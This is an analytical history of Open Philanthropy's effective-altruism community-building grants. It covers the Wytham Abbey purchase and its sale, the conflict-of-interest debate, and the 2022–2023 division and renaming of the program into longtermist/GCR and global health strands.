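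With more money available, a grant didn't have to be as good as before to be worth making. Most of the grants she was used to seeing would now qualify easily, so studying them further would rarely change the decision, and some weaker ideas would qualify too. The main constraint was therefore the number of people who could find or create projects, and she wanted to save their time even if that cost more.

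Zabel compared two ways of helping people into useful careers. A grant to 80,000 Hours pays skilled advisors to talk to people one at a time. A scholarship gives money directly to a student and uses little of anyone else's time. She expected scholarships to achieve less per dollar but possibly more per hour of work by people in EA. She wrote that the team would ideally have a trusted exchange rate between hours and dollars, so that it could add the two together. It did not have one, so "time-effectiveness" was a rule of thumb.

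The team had already opened applications for undergraduate scholarships, early-career funding, university course development and outreach projects. Zabel could imagine a larger team spending tens of millions of dollars more on recruiting AI safety researchers, producing and advertising books and videos, teaching careful reasoning, and reaching people outside the English-speaking West. She also expected to work more with high school students.

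The argument was reasonable but depended heavily on money being plentiful. Evaluating less also made the team less likely to notice mistakes and find reasons to stop. Many new community-building projects had started, and Zabel said that if the community did not begin growing faster within a year or two, she would become much more pessimistic about the value of much of the team's work.

### What the 2020 survey found

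Some of the evidence that earlier grants had worked came from a survey that Zabel and Rose ran between September and November 2020 to learn what had led people into longtermist work and helped them do it well. Rose published results in August 2021, in posts including *Introduction & Takeaways* and *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*.

They asked advisors in fields such as AI safety and biosecurity to recommend people whose careers seemed especially valuable. Of the 242 people they invited, 217 responded, an unusually high rate for a questionnaire that probably took about three hours. Each respondent could take $200 or have it donated to charity. Members of the Committee for Effective Altruism Support then helped give each respondent a weight, a rough guess at how much good that person's career would do. In the weighted results, someone with a weight of 100 counted as much as two people with weights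 of 50.

The efforts differed widely in impact, but by much less than Zabel and Rose had thought possible. They had thought a few might have more than 100 times as much impact as the rest. Across the 34 organizations, writings, groups and discussion platforms they asked about, Rose found that respondents gave organizations 60% to 70% of the credit for increasing their impact, writings 20% to 30%, and local groups and discussion platforms 10% to 20%. When a separate question included conversations with particular people, respondents gave these about 30% of the credit, and organizations' share fell to about 40%.

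80,000 Hours, CEA, FHI and local and university groups did well on several measures, as did the writings of Nick Bostrom, Peter Singer and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI. Groups at four universities (Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard) received 40% to 55% of the credit given to groups. Respondents first heard of EA or related ideas at age 20 on average, but thought 16 would have been the best age, which fits Zabel's interest in high schools.

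The survey results support the view that the program was funding organizations that mattered to people its advisors admired, but they are weaker evidence that the grants caused this. Rose stressed that the survey mostly captured success stories, since people whom these groups had put off entirely would not have been invited. Some advisors who recommended respondents also worked at organizations in the survey. Respondents had to judge for themselves what had influenced them, and many results came from small numbers of people.

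Rose thought most of the influences the survey recorded had occurred between 2015 and 2018, and respondents had first heard of EA in 2015 on average, before Open Philanthropy made its first large grants in the area. The survey therefore mostly covers a period when these organizations were much smaller. It could help justify renewing their funding, but it could not show that several times as much money would produce several times as many people like the respondents.

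### The mistakes Zabel listed

Zabel thought she should have hired more people sooner, accepted more risk that a new hire would not work out, and been more willing to part with those who did not. She had been slow to value time over money and had asked grantees for too much information for too long. She also wished she had argued harder for promising grants with little evidence behind them. Fear of unpleasant outcomes and of damage to her reputation had sometimes held her back. She had taken on too many projects, which kept her team from focusing on the ones that deserved it.

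Most of these errors came from too much caution, but she saw different risks ahead. She worried that the team would favor projects with impressive numbers or famous names, and that a larger staff would force her to rely more on such signs. She noticed that she flinched from very pessimistic views about AI, partly because if they were right, people in her position had less chance to help. She also thought grantmakers spent too long on borderline decisions, where by definition little is at stake.

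She did not name any grant she regretted making. Critics soon cited the Wytham Abbey purchase, which her team had agreed to fund four months earlier, as an example of a grant that should not have been made.

### Wytham Abbey

The charity that legally housed CEA, 80,000 Hours and other projects bought Wytham Abbey, a fifteenth-century manor house near Oxford. The charity was itself named the Centre for Effective Altruism until August 2022, when it became the Effective Ventures Foundation (EVF). Because of the shared name, many people thought that the organization behind the EA conferences had bought the house.

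Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2022* (2022) dates the purchase to April 1, 2022, and puts the cost at £14,976,340. Open Philanthropy's support also covered renovation and running costs. In June 2023, Open Philanthropy said its two grants totaled £17.3 million, and Good Ventures later reported the total as £17,324,697, or about $23.2 million.

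Owen Cotton-Barratt, an EVF trustee, proposed the project and raised the money, and he and his wife paid a small part of the cost. He had been impressed by specialist research centers such as Oberwolfach in Germany, where mathematicians meet for workshops without having to organize them. He looked at two cheaper country houses, priced at about £6 million and £9 million, but both needed expensive work that would probably have taken years. The Abbey also had several rooms large enough for more than 40 people.

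Zabel, who had investigated the grant, explained in an EA Forum comment why Open Philanthropy agreed to it. The survey and her team's experience suggested that meeting people in person often influenced major career decisions. The number of events was growing, good venues filled up early, and renting one near a center of EA activity often cost $30,000 to $100,000. Organizers also lost time getting to know each new venue. Because EVF could resell the house, her team treated the real cost as a few million dollars. Money was plentiful in November 2021, and the team was experimenting with saying yes by default to projects that were ready to start.

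The purchase attracted wide attention in the community in late 2022, shortly after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose foundation had been another major EA funder. Critics asked how a movement devoted to cost-effectiveness could justify buying a manor house, and why nobody had published the calculation. Some suspected that people had found reasons to buy something they would enjoy using. Others complained that the charity had not announced the project and Open Philanthropy had not published the grant. In the discussion of *Reflections on Wytham Abbey*, the post's author wrote that the issue was "about being virtuous" rather than appearing virtuous, and the person whose question had started the debate agreed.

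Zabel replied that the Abbey grant was one of many in Open Philanthropy's backlog of unpublished grants. She regretted that her team had mostly considered how the purchase would reflect on Open Philanthropy and had thought too little about the wider community. But she thought funders should rarely reject a good grant because of how it looks. She did not know whether she would make the same grant again now that much less money was available.

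The most serious objection concerned Zabel's seat on the charity's board. Companies House lists her as a director from July 18, 2019, to March 28, 2024, so she had been on the board for more than two years when Open Philanthropy committed the money. Cotton-Barratt, who requested it, had been a fellow director since March 2020. One critic with long experience of nonprofits did not accuse her of bad faith, but asked why another staff member could not have investigated a grant of this size.

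Zabel answered that large funders often have people on the boards of organizations they support. She had joined partly because each role would help her in the other, including when she investigated grants to EVF. The leaders of both organizations knew about this, and EVF did not pay her. Others defended the arrangement by comparing her to an investor who takes a seat on a start-up's board to watch over the money.

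This is a good argument for having someone from Open Philanthropy on the board, but a weaker one for having the same person judge the grant, since Zabel could have told a colleague what she knew. Beckstead had held the same two roles in 2017, so Open Philanthropy had had several years to consider the problem. In its accounts, the charity, Effective Ventures Foundation (UK), disclosed £1,478,708 from the FTX Foundation as a related-party transaction because one of the charity's trustees ran that foundation, but it listed no such transactions with Open Philanthropy. This may be because Zabel did not run Open Philanthropy.

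Open Philanthropy later decided to stop funding the Abbey and recommended selling it. Max Daniel, who led that evaluation, found that the Abbey's benefits did not justify even its running costs under the stricter standard Open Philanthropy had adopted after November 2022. It would have comfortably met the old standard. Bad publicity was among the ten most important considerations but not the top three. Daniel called it "basically a tragic story" in which events beyond anyone's control had made a well-run project too expensive.

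That is only partly convincing. Nobody at Open Philanthropy could easily have foreseen the fall in available money, but Daniel also found that the number of bedrooms and bathrooms limited which events the house suited, and the team could have checked that before the purchase. The resale value was also central to the original case. Zabel's team had accepted that it might lose money but thought it unlikely to lose most of the investment. EVF completed the sale in November 2025 for £5.95 million, about 60% less than it had paid. Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026) took the sale price from the charity's accounts. At the exchange rate of the original grants, the loss was about $12 million, enough to rent venues for 120 to 400 events at the prices Zabel had quoted.

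## How the work was divided into two strands and renamed, 2018 to 2023

Open Philanthropy treated effective altruism as a single focus area until 2022, though it had been planning since 2018 to divide its money between giving aimed at the long-run future and giving aimed at people and animals alive now.

### Separate budgets for different worldviews

In *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy* (January 2018), Karnofsky proposed dividing the available money into "buckets," each serving a different worldview. He used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs, about morality or how to handle uncertainty, that favor a certain kind of giving. A longtermist bucket would fund whatever most improved civilization's long-run prospects. Near-termist buckets would fund benefits that people could in principle observe within about 50 years. One might count only benefits to humans,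 while another would also give considerable weight to animals such as chickens.

The alternative was to compare all grants on one scale, which Karnofsky resisted because one cause could then take all the money. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a chicken matters 1% as much as a human and a 50% chance that it does not matter at all, so that on average they value a chicken at 0.5% of a human. If a dollar spent on chicken welfare campaigns could improve 1,000 years of chicken life, it would do as much good as improving five years of human life. If GiveWell's top charities needed $500 to improve one year of human life, the chicken campaigns would look 2,500 times as good per dollar and would get all the money. Karnofsky expected longtermism to dominate in a similar way, because so many people could live in the future.

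If Open Philanthropy divided its money into buckets, it would compare each grant only with other uses of the same bucket's money, including saving it for later. It would therefore judge grants by several standards instead of one.

Staff would set the size of each bucket by considering how plausible they found each worldview and how much would be at stake if it were correct. They would also imagine deals between the worldviews. For example, the longtermist bucket might get more money if the risk of civilizational collapse turned out to be unusually high, and less if it were low. The funders of Good Ventures would make the final decision.

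Open Philanthropy expected to recommend at least 50% of its available capital for longtermist giving and about 10% for "straightforward charity," which for the time being meant GiveWell's recommendations. It also expected to recommend at least $50 million a year for policy work and the same for scientific research. Karnofsky warned that all these figures could easily change.

He listed "long-termist effective altruist efforts" among the possible uses of the longtermist money but did not say which bucket would fund other EA projects. Karnofsky's plans for 2018 still treated effective altruism as a single area.

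### What CEA's grant pages show

In February 2019, Open Philanthropy described its general support for CEA as part of its work on "growing and empowering the EA community." In February 2021, it placed the same kind of support under "growing the community of people doing research on humanity's long-run future." The later description is odd for an organization that ran general EA conferences and supported local groups, and it suggests that Open Philanthropy by then valued CEA mainly for its effect on longtermist work.

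In March 2022, however, Good Ventures returned to the earlier wording. It described two more grants to CEA, totaling $26 million, as intended to grow and empower the EA community. The changes in Open Philanthropy's management are better evidence than the grant wording of when the division took effect.

### Two chief executives

In June 2021, Open Philanthropy promoted Alexander Berger, one of its co-founders, to co-chief executive alongside Karnofsky. Each reported directly to the board. Karnofsky explained in *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO* that the promotion formalized an existing division of labor. Berger led most of the work aimed at verifiable results within people's lifetimes, while Karnofsky increasingly concentrated on the very long-run future.

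Berger took charge of global health, farm animal welfare, scientific research and criminal justice reform, among other causes. Karnofsky kept biosecurity, AI risk and the work of bringing more people into longtermist causes, whether or not they belonged to the EA community. This put the whole EA program on the longtermist side, although some of its grantees also worked on global health and animal welfare.

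Open Philanthropy renamed Berger's portfolio Global Health and Wellbeing (GHW) because it thought "near-termism" wrongly implied that people doing this work did not value future generations. Karnofsky said the GHW team put more weight on evidence and track records and could usually expect recognizable results within about ten years. The GHW team judged grants by how much they improved health or wellbeing. The longtermist team judged them by how much they raised the probability of a very long-lasting, positive future, and it might not become clear for decades whether some of its main assumptions were right.

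### What payment from the longtermist budget meant

In her March 2022 *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team*, Zabel wrote that her team's money came from the "longtermist budget." Unlike the AI and biosecurity teams, hers worked on risks only indirectly, through the people it recruited and supported. The team compared its grants with the least valuable grant the longtermist budget would otherwise fund.

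This standard suited some EA projects much better than others. Suppose an EA group persuades donors to give an extra $5 million for malaria nets. The nets are the main benefit from a global health perspective, but they count for very little from a longtermist one, so the group has to show that it also brings people or money to longtermist work. A very good fundraising group could therefore fail to meet the standard, which was the only one Open Philanthropy had for EA grants.

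Under this test, Zabel's team still sometimes funded projects that were not directly about longtermist priorities, because it thought they were valuable enough for building the movement. But its reasons for funding them could differ from the grantees' reasons for doing the work, and a group that wanted to expand its global health work could not count on that work to attract more funding.

### The global health and wellbeing strand

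On February 22, 2022, Open Philanthropy announced that it was looking for someone to run a separate EA program for GHW. In *New Grantmaking Program* (2022), Open Philanthropy's Zachary Robinson wrote that many EA projects did not fit the existing program's longtermist focus but met the GHW standard. The new program officer would have at least $10 million to give in the first year. By comparison, Zabel's team had committed more than $65 million by March 2022. Robinson said Open Philanthropy did not expect to reduce its longtermist grants to make room for the new program.

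Open Philanthropy had already made some grants of this kind. It had supported Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start new charities, to create animal welfare charities. It had also supported Founders Pledge, one of its first EA grantees in 2016. Founders Pledge raised money for longtermist charities too, but Robinson wrote that its effect on GHW charities alone justified the grant. The two programs would operate independently but could jointly fund a project that had a strong case under both standards.

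According to Open Philanthropy, the GHW strand was one of the two teams that replaced the Committee for Effective Altruism Support in February 2022. Karnofsky and Berger listed it as a new focus area in *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022* and said they were still hiring a program officer to lead it.

Open Philanthropy announced its choice, James Snowden, on July 21, 2022. He had spent more than five years at GiveWell, where he led its work on policy and advocacy, and had worked at CEA before that. In *Incoming Program Officer for Effective Altruism Community Growth (Global Health and Wellbeing)*, Robinson suggested that Snowden might fund projects to:

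- interest people in EA in a wider range of countries
- encourage donations to effective organizations working on GHW causes
- develop ideas for new charities
- help people choose careers in these fields

Some of the first grants followed this list closely. The GHW strand's 2022 grants included Effektiv Spenden, which raises money from German speakers for effective charities, and Ayuda Efectiva, a similar organization. The longtermist strand's grants that year included 80,000 Hours, the course provider BlueDot Impact, a new journal called *Asterisk*, and translations of EA writing. Several of these projects dealt with EA in general or with more than one cause. The strands therefore differed mainly in which benefits Open Philanthropy counted, and a longtermist grant could still pay for general EA work.

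### The change of name in 2023

Berger became the sole chief executive on July 27, 2023, ending the arrangement with two. Karnofsky (2023) wrote in *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy* that he would work only on AI, as Director of AI Strategy. Emily Oehlsen took over GHW. Open Philanthropy kept both portfolios but soon renamed the longtermist one.

The team was probably renamed in the summer of 2023, though the exact date is unclear. Zabel still used a version of her team's old name in June. On September 26, Open Philanthropy published a post called *New Roles on Our Global Catastrophic Risks Team*, and by September 29 its hiring post on the EA Forum used the name "GCR Capacity Building." In a footnote, Open Philanthropy (2023) explained that this was the former Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism) team. On the job page, it also used the new name for the whole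 portfolio and described the Global Catastrophic Risks team as "formerly known as the Longtermism team."

Staff explained the change in October, when asked about it during Open Philanthropy's *AMA* (2023), an online question session about the new jobs. They said that people did not need to accept longtermism to work on risks from AI and biology. They had chosen the name from a few candidates after a survey. They did not think it implied any particular change of strategy, since it reflected how they had been working for some time.

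They also said that "global catastrophic risks" had been the original name for this part of Open Philanthropy. That was true of the portfolio but not of the program, which was taking a name Open Philanthropy had once used for a different kind of work. Karnofsky had kept the two kinds of work separate in 2015, and Open Philanthropy still did so in August 2018.

### Zabel's case for talking about the risks directly

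Zabel had argued for this approach at greater length in *EA and Longtermism*, published on June 2, 2023. She presented it as her own view, not Open Philanthropy's official position. She had written most of it in July 2022 as a memo for a retreat.

Many people who worked on existential risk had first become interested in EA, then come to believe that the far future mattered enormously, and concluded from this that they should reduce the risk of extinction. Zabel thought this route had worked well but put off people who found it too philosophical or did not think of themselves as do-gooders. It was also unnecessary if the danger was close, because someone who believes that new technology might soon kill them and their family already has a reason to prevent that, whatever they think about people living thousands of years from now.

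She doubted that anyone starting from scratch in 2023 would choose EA as the main way to interest people in these risks. Ten years earlier the risks had seemed more distant, so a person's views about future generations mattered more. Since then AI had advanced quickly, a growing number of credible people had argued that it was dangerous, and the COVID-19 pandemic had made engineered diseases easier to take seriously.

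Zabel also thought there was something dishonest about introducing people to EA as a broad project while hoping they would work on one particular set of risks. Some people who worked on global health and animal welfare felt that longtermists were damaging their reputation and taking over shared spaces such as the EA Global conferences. She thought more separation might help both sides.

The program's own experience was the best evidence against her proposal. She acknowledged that a surprisingly large share of the people doing valuable work on existential risk had come through EA. She said she knew relatively few who had been drawn to it by the risks alone, although this was less true in 2023 than when she first wrote the memo. She therefore recommended moving a moderate share of outreach away from EA for a few years while keeping the EA route strong.

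One commenter pointed out that an earlier generation could have made the same argument for a different cause. If people in EA had stopped explaining their principles in the early 2010s and promoted effective charities instead, they might have taken much longer to notice existential risk. This is a strong objection to replacing EA outreach altogether, but a weaker one to the partial shift Zabel proposed. The commenter also said that people had an incentive not to disagree with EA funders, which was one reason to disagree publicly.

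### Tom Barnes's objection

On November 27, 2023, Tom Barnes criticized the wider move from longtermism to GCRs in an EA Forum post in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*. He cited the program's new name, Zabel's essay and similar changes at other organizations. He expected the move to bring in more people and money, which he thought was good, but guessed that the change was almost entirely due to concerns about public relations.

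He worried mainly that the two ideas imply different priorities. A disaster that kills 99% of humanity is almost as bad for people alive today as one that kills everyone, but for a longtermist the difference is enormous if the survivors can rebuild. A longtermist may also care about making a surviving civilization much better or reforming institutions, and the term "global catastrophic risks" covers neither very well.

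Barnes also doubted that reducing these risks was the best way to help people and animals alive today. If reducing them was not the best way, people who cared only about the present should support global health or animal welfare instead. If it was, he could not see why EA donors should keep giving to those causes, since the usual reason for doing so was that different worldviews favored different kinds of giving. He worried that people recruited directly into work on these risks would be less likely to change direction if the case for it failed. He also thought it would be somewhat deceptive to give people one reason for the work while privately relying on another.

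Several people disagreed with him. One technical AI safety researcher replied that she was not a longtermist herself, and that the new wording therefore described a real coalition rather than just being a way to appeal to the public. Another commenter said his organization's rough estimates favored preventing catastrophes even when they counted only the next ten years, although the estimates left out animal welfare. A third said he knew of no research on whether the new language was better for public relations.

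Zabel replied that for her the change was not mostly about public relations, and cited her 2022 draft as evidence. She thought many people doing outreach were already focused on GCRs or AI and had kept using less accurate terms out of habit. Since then she had come to expect advanced AI sooner, which made her favor "GCR" even more. The draft is good evidence of her own reasons but weaker evidence of why Open Philanthropy renamed the whole portfolio a year later, although the reason staff gave in October was very close to hers.

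Barnes's question about worldviews is harder to answer. In 2018 Open Philanthropy created separate budgets because it did not think it could fairly compare longtermist grants with others. But Karnofsky wrote in the same post that the benefits to people alive now might justify reducing catastrophic risks. The more Open Philanthropy relies on that argument, the more reason it has to compare this work directly with global health. In the question session, staff explained why people who were not longtermists could do the work, but did not say whether the change affected how Open Philanthropy compared grants across the two portfolios.

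### New descriptions for old grants

Open Philanthropy also applied the new language to grants it had made years earlier. Good Ventures publishes its own copies of the grant descriptions, and some of these seem to keep the original wording. The table compares the two versions for four rounds of funding to CEA.

| Award date | Amount | Whose growth the grant supports, according to Good Ventures | According to Open Philanthropy's later page |
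|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | $2,688,000 | The EA community | People focused on reducing GCRs |
| September 2019 | $1,755,921 | The EA community | People focused on reducing GCRs |
| February 2021 | $7,500,000 | People researching humanity's long-run future | The same |
| March 2022 | $26,000,000 | The EA community | People focused on reducing GCRs |

Later editing of Open Philanthropy's page for the 2018 grant almost certainly explains why the purpose of CEA's funding appears to change only a year after the first large grant. Good Ventures' *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support (2018)* still gives the purpose as "growing and empowering the EA community." Comparing the two organizations' pages for the September 2019 grant shows the same thing.

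Open Philanthropy left some descriptions unchanged. Its page for the February 2019 grant still refers to the EA community, and Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy use the same wording for the 2021 grants. The new labels may help people find all of the program's grants in one place, but they make its focus on catastrophic risks look older and more consistent than it was.

By mid-2025 Open Philanthropy had renamed the GHW strand "Effective Giving & Careers," so neither strand had "effective altruism" in its name. The other strand had made more than 1,310 grants worth over $500 million, according to Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building*. It was still supporting CEA, which received about $23.2 million in May 2024. After Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, it said it expected to continue all the work Good Ventures had been funding.
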